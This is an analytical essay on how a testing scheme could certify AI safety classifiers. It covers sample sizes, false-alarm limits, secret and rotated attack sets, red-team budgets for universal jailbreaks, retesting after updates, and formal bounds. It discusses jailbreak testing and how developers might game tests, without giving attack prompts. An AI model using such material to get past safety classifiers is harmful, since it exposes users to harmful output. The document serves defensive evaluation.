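### A plan with 4,200 attacks

Suppose a scheme uses 14 families, as many as FIDO has species, with 300 prompts each. The laboratory spreads each family evenly over 12 harm topics, so every combination of family and topic has 25 prompts. If the classifier misses none of the 300 prompts in a family, the 95% upper bound *p* on its miss rate for that family is:

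(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.01

The bound is about 1%, half the 2% that a clean result on 150 independent spoof attempts would give. The laboratory can also sort the same prompts by topic. Each topic has 350 prompts, so a clean result gives an upper bound of 0.9%. For a single combination of family and topic, the bound would be 11%, so those results are useful only as a warning.

The 300 prompts have to be genuinely different. If the laboratory writes *n* prompts by rewording each request *m* times, and *r* is the correlation between results for the same request, the prompts are worth roughly this many independent ones:

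*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

With 30 requests reworded ten times each, and a modest correlation of 0.2 between results for rewordings of the same request, the 300 prompts give about as much information as 107 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises to 2.8%. If all rewordings of a request gave the same result, the bound would be 9.5%.

A rule that a classifier may not miss a single prompt would be too strict. A more practical rule would require 95% confidence that the miss rate in each family is below 5%. This allows up to 8 misses in 300. The table shows how often a classifier would pass all 14 families if it had the same miss rate in each:

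| True miss rate in every family | Chance of passing if no misses are allowed | Chance of passing if 8 misses per family are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 66% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | Almost 0% | 95% |
| 2% | Almost 0% | 10% |

A classifier that missed 5% of one family would pass the test for that family only about 3% of the time. To be reasonably sure of a certificate, a developer would therefore have to keep the miss rate near 1% in every family. Many current classifiers would fail, probably including Llama Guard 4, which had a 31% miss rate in Meta's test, so the scheme owner might have to start with a looser limit and tighten it later.

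### Harmless requests and the false alarm limit

A classifier that flags everything would pass under this plan. The laboratory also needs to test harmless prompts, and the scheme needs to limit how many of them the classifier may flag.

As with the tools in Ofcom's scheme, a low false alarm rate can still mean that most flags are wrong. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others:

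0.95 × 1,000 = 950 true flags

0.005 × 9,999,000 ≈ 50,000 false flags

Only 1.9% of the flags are correct, and catching all 1,000 harmful requests would raise that share to just 2.0%. A false alarm rate of 0.05%, about the share of real traffic that Constitutional Classifiers++ flags, would cut false flags to about 5,000 and raise the share of correct flags to 16%.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology classifier that blocked almost all biology queries. In August 2026 it rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own testing. A test consisting only of attacks, with no limit on wrongly blocked queries, might well have given the launch version the better score, although that version was far less useful to a doctor or a student.

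The right limit on false flags also depends on what happens after a flag. When Fable 5's biology classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers it, which is less disruptive than a refusal. A classifier that closes accounts automatically would need a much stricter limit.

To test how a classifier handles ordinary requests, a laboratory could use 10,000 harmless prompts. If the classifier flags no more than four, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%. These prompts have to stay secret too. Cunningham et al. set some of their thresholds on a public collection of real conversations, which is sensible during development, but a certifier who used the same collection would learn little about how the classifier handles other traffic.

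The laboratory should add harmless prompts that look harmful, because a classifier can do well on ordinary traffic by reacting to alarming words. XSTest is a public set of such prompts, in which "kill" might refer to ending a computer process. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false alarm rate of 4.8% on XSTest for its classifier. In *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical AI safety, a classifier based on Claude Sonnet flagged 16 of 100 XSTest prompts and one based on GPT-4.1-mini flagged 45.

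*MultiTurnPSB* takes the 16% to mean that one in six legitimate queries would be flagged. This is too pessimistic, because XSTest consists of prompts chosen to be confusing and most real queries aren't. A certificate should give separate rates for ordinary and look-alike prompts.

The best look-alikes would be harmless prompts in the same style as the attacks. The laboratory could write 300 for each attack family, such as a role-play about planning a birthday party to match the role-play attacks. A classifier that flags every role-play would stop all the attacks in that family but also flag all 300 harmless prompts. This guards against the shortcut that Fomin found, where a classifier can recognise the source of a prompt instead of judging what it asks for.

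### Defences against retraining

Keeping the test set secret is the basic defence against a developer who trains on the test. The main drawback is the work of writing, checking and labeling thousands of prompts that outsiders can't inspect for mistakes. Each verdict also leaks a little information about the set, which makes it less useful over time, as the leakage bound shows.

Rotation slows this wear. If the laboratory replaces a third of its attack prompts after each round, no prompt stays in use for more than three rounds. The laboratory can publish the retired prompts so outsiders can check the labels and developers get new training data. But it has to write 1,400 new prompts each time, and these may be easier or harder than the old ones. To measure the difference, it could run both sets on a few open-weight classifiers that it never updates. Rotation helps less if the same staff keep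 writing prompts in the same style.

Fresh attacks are harder to prepare for, because the laboratory writes them after the developer has handed in the classifier. They are also expensive, and two developers tested a month apart will face different attacks. Automatically recombining known techniques lowers the cost but doesn't produce new techniques. FAR.AI therefore also held some attacks back when it launched its leaderboard.

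The test works only if the developer cannot change the classifier during it. The strictest solution, which extends FIDO's rule for software-only products, is for the laboratory to run a frozen copy, including the policy and threshold, on computers it controls. The developer would have to trust the laboratory with valuable software, and in some cases with the guarded model. Many developers would probably refuse, since the Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to get only the information they need and model weights to be protected. The laboratory would also need to check that the public service uses the version it tested.

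Reporting only a pass or a fail limits what the developer learns about the withheld set, but it also makes real weaknesses harder to fix, and users stay exposed in the meantime. A good compromise would be for the laboratory to give the developer full details of the fresh attacks, which it won't use again, and only a pass or a fail on the withheld set.

Limits on retries reduce both leakage and the chance of passing by luck. A scheme might allow two tests every six months, although an honest developer who fixed a problem in a week would then have to wait. The scheme owner would need a single register of attempts across all laboratories to stop developers from evading the limit by switching laboratories or names, and should print the number of attempts on the certificate.

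### Skilled attackers with a stated budget

Fixed prompts can't represent an attacker who learns from each refusal. A scheme also needs human testers who adapt in the same way, with a stated limit on their time and queries, much as iBeta limits the hours and materials for each species of fake. A certificate could then state, for example, that four experienced testers with 40 hours and 5,000 queries each found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works on most harmful requests in a field. A universal jailbreak is the closest counterpart to the "golden fake" of a Common Criteria evaluation, and finding one should be enough to fail the classifier.

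FAR.AI expresses the budget in dollars. In July 2026 it tested four AI systems under the same conditions and estimated how much an attacker using FAR.AI's software would spend to find a universal jailbreak. Grok 4.5 cost $58 to break across every field tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000. These figures cover whole systems, including the models' own refusals, and assume an attacker who makes little effort. FAR.AI notes that expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models, and it doesn't regard a good result as a certificate of safety.

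A budget makes results easier to compare, but they still depend heavily on chance and skill. Anthropic's figures for several versions of its classifiers show both problems. Cunningham et al. counted a vulnerability as high-risk if it got detailed harmful answers to more than five of eight target questions:

| Version | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 |
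| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 |
| Two stages with internal probes | 1 | 198,000 |

The rate of vulnerabilities fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand queries between the first and last versions. But if the two versions were equally strong, there would still be about a 15% chance that the last accounted for at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in them. Anthropic also changed the target questions and the testers' rewards between versions. The last version may well be better, but these counts alone are weak evidence that it is.

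The third version shows how much the testers' skill matters. Testers in Anthropic's reward programme found no universal jailbreak for it, but experts outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

### What a test through the developer's service reveals

A laboratory can write attacks to keep secret, add new ones, rotate them and hire skilled testers without the developer's help. It needs the developer to supply a frozen copy of the classifier and usually the model without the classifier. Whether developers receive only a verdict, and how often they can retry, depends mainly on the scheme owner and the other laboratories.

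Without a frozen copy of the classifier, the laboratory has to send its prompts through the developer's service. Anthropic, for example, runs its classifiers on every request to Fable 5. The developer can log each prompt's text, account and time, along with the classifier's decision. A developer that recognised the laboratory's account would have nearly the whole attack suite. It could guess that most of the prompts were meant to be harmful and see which ones got through. It could also apply a stricter threshold to that account during the test.

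Mixing the attacks with harmless prompts makes them harder to pick out, and using ordinary customer accounts makes the laboratory harder to recognise. It is still safest to assume that no prompt sent through the service can be reused, so the next test would need 4,200 new attacks.

Secret testing also has problems. Gleave notes that looking for harmful outputs breaks developers' usage policies and that legal protections for researchers may not clearly apply. Anthropic also analyses patterns of misuse after the fact, so it might close the account of a laboratory that sent thousands of attacks. The laboratory therefore needs written permission, but the agreement could cover several months so that the developer wouldn't know exactly when to expect the test.

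### When the classifier changes

Fable 5 had at least two major classifier updates in its first two months. Anthropic released it on June 9, 2026, after the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had helped test its safeguards for thousands of hours. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls because of the bypass Amazon had reported, and Anthropic suspended access. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases and restored access on July 1. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. In August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier.

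A certificate that covered only one version would have expired on the day of the June fix. If retesting then took months, as Ofcom's consultants expected for British accreditation, Anthropic would have had to either keep using a certified classifier with a known weakness or deploy the fixed one without certification. A certificate that stayed valid through every update would have covered the new classifier without any test. The 99% figure wouldn't help much, because it applies to one known method and doesn't measure the increase in false alarms.

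According to Anthropic, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This shows that retesting within weeks is possible, at least when a government is pressing for it.

| Rule | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retest after every change | The certificate always covers a tested version | Frequent updates wear out the withheld set |
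| Random spot checks | They can reveal unreported changes and a classifier that is switched off | Small samples miss gradual decline |
| Short validity | No result can become very old | The classifier can change before the certificate expires |

Retesting after every change is more practical for classifiers than for spoof detectors, because a laboratory can run thousands of stored prompts in hours. But under the leakage bound, issuing 52 weekly verdicts would raise the possible error in the miss rate across all 4,200 attacks from about 2 points to 7. The laboratory would therefore have to rotate its prompts more often for a developer who updates every week.

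Spot checks take little work and would quickly reveal that a classifier is switched off on a route they cover, but they are much worse at detecting a small decline. If the miss rate rose from 1% to 5%, a check with 50 prompts would show at most one miss about 28% of the time.

Certificates should be valid only briefly because both the attacks and the classifier change. Three years, the term of FIDO's face verification certificates, would be far too long. Six months seems more reasonable, with new attacks used in the tests at each renewal.

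The best rule would probably combine all three. A developer could release an urgent fix at once, and the scheme's public register would mark the new version as awaiting a retest. The laboratory would have two weeks to run the withheld attacks and the harmless prompts. If the new version failed, it would lose the certificate, but the developer could keep using it if it was safer than the old one. Spot checks would cover the time between retests.

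### Mathematical guarantees

Unlike a test, a mathematical proof could in principle cover attacks that nobody has tried. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) attempted such proofs in *Beyond Red-Teaming* for three classifiers they had trained themselves, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They looked only at toxic language.

A classifier of this kind first turns a text into a long list of numbers, *x*. Its last layer multiplies each number by a weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. It flags the text if the score exceeds the threshold. Kezins and colleagues took the lists for 10,000 harmful texts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u* for each number. The lowest total anywhere in the box is:

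*z*_min = Σ min(*w*ᵢ*l*ᵢ, *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + *b*

A higher total gives a higher score, so if the score at this point exceeds the threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. For example, suppose there are two numbers and *b* is 0. The first number has weight 2 and lies between 1 and 2, and the second has weight −1 and lies between 0 and 1. The lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. The box passes if the threshold is 0.5 but fails if it is 0.8.

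Every box failed for all three classifiers, even when Kezins and colleagues replaced the single box with several smaller ones. They conclude that the classifiers have safety holes that ordinary testing can't rule out. But some of the harmful texts used to build the boxes scored as low as 0.002, well below the thresholds. Any box that contains a text the classifier misses must fail, and running the harmful texts through the classifier would have revealed the same misses.

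Kezins and colleagues also tried a weaker guarantee. They fitted bell-shaped probability distributions to the harmful texts and calculated how much of the probability lay above the threshold, which was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. BERT reached 100% with a lower threshold, but its precision at that threshold implies that it flagged 59 of the 100 harmless test texts. Llama's guarantee was only 80% even though it caught all 100 harmful texts in the ordinary test and wrongly flagged only three harmless ones. These percentages depend on how well the fitted distribution describes real harmful texts, so they aren't guarantees about what attackers will send.

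The proof also covers only the last layer. It doesn't show how the rest of the network will turn a new text into numbers, and a disguise may well succeed by moving a harmful request outside the box. The proof gives no guarantee for harms missing from the original 10,000 texts. The method also can't turn a weak point inside the box back into a prompt that a developer could study.

Even so, the calculation is fast and exact. A laboratory with a frozen copy could use it after an update to look for regions where the classifier had become weaker. The laboratory would still need prompts to find out whether attackers can reach those regions.
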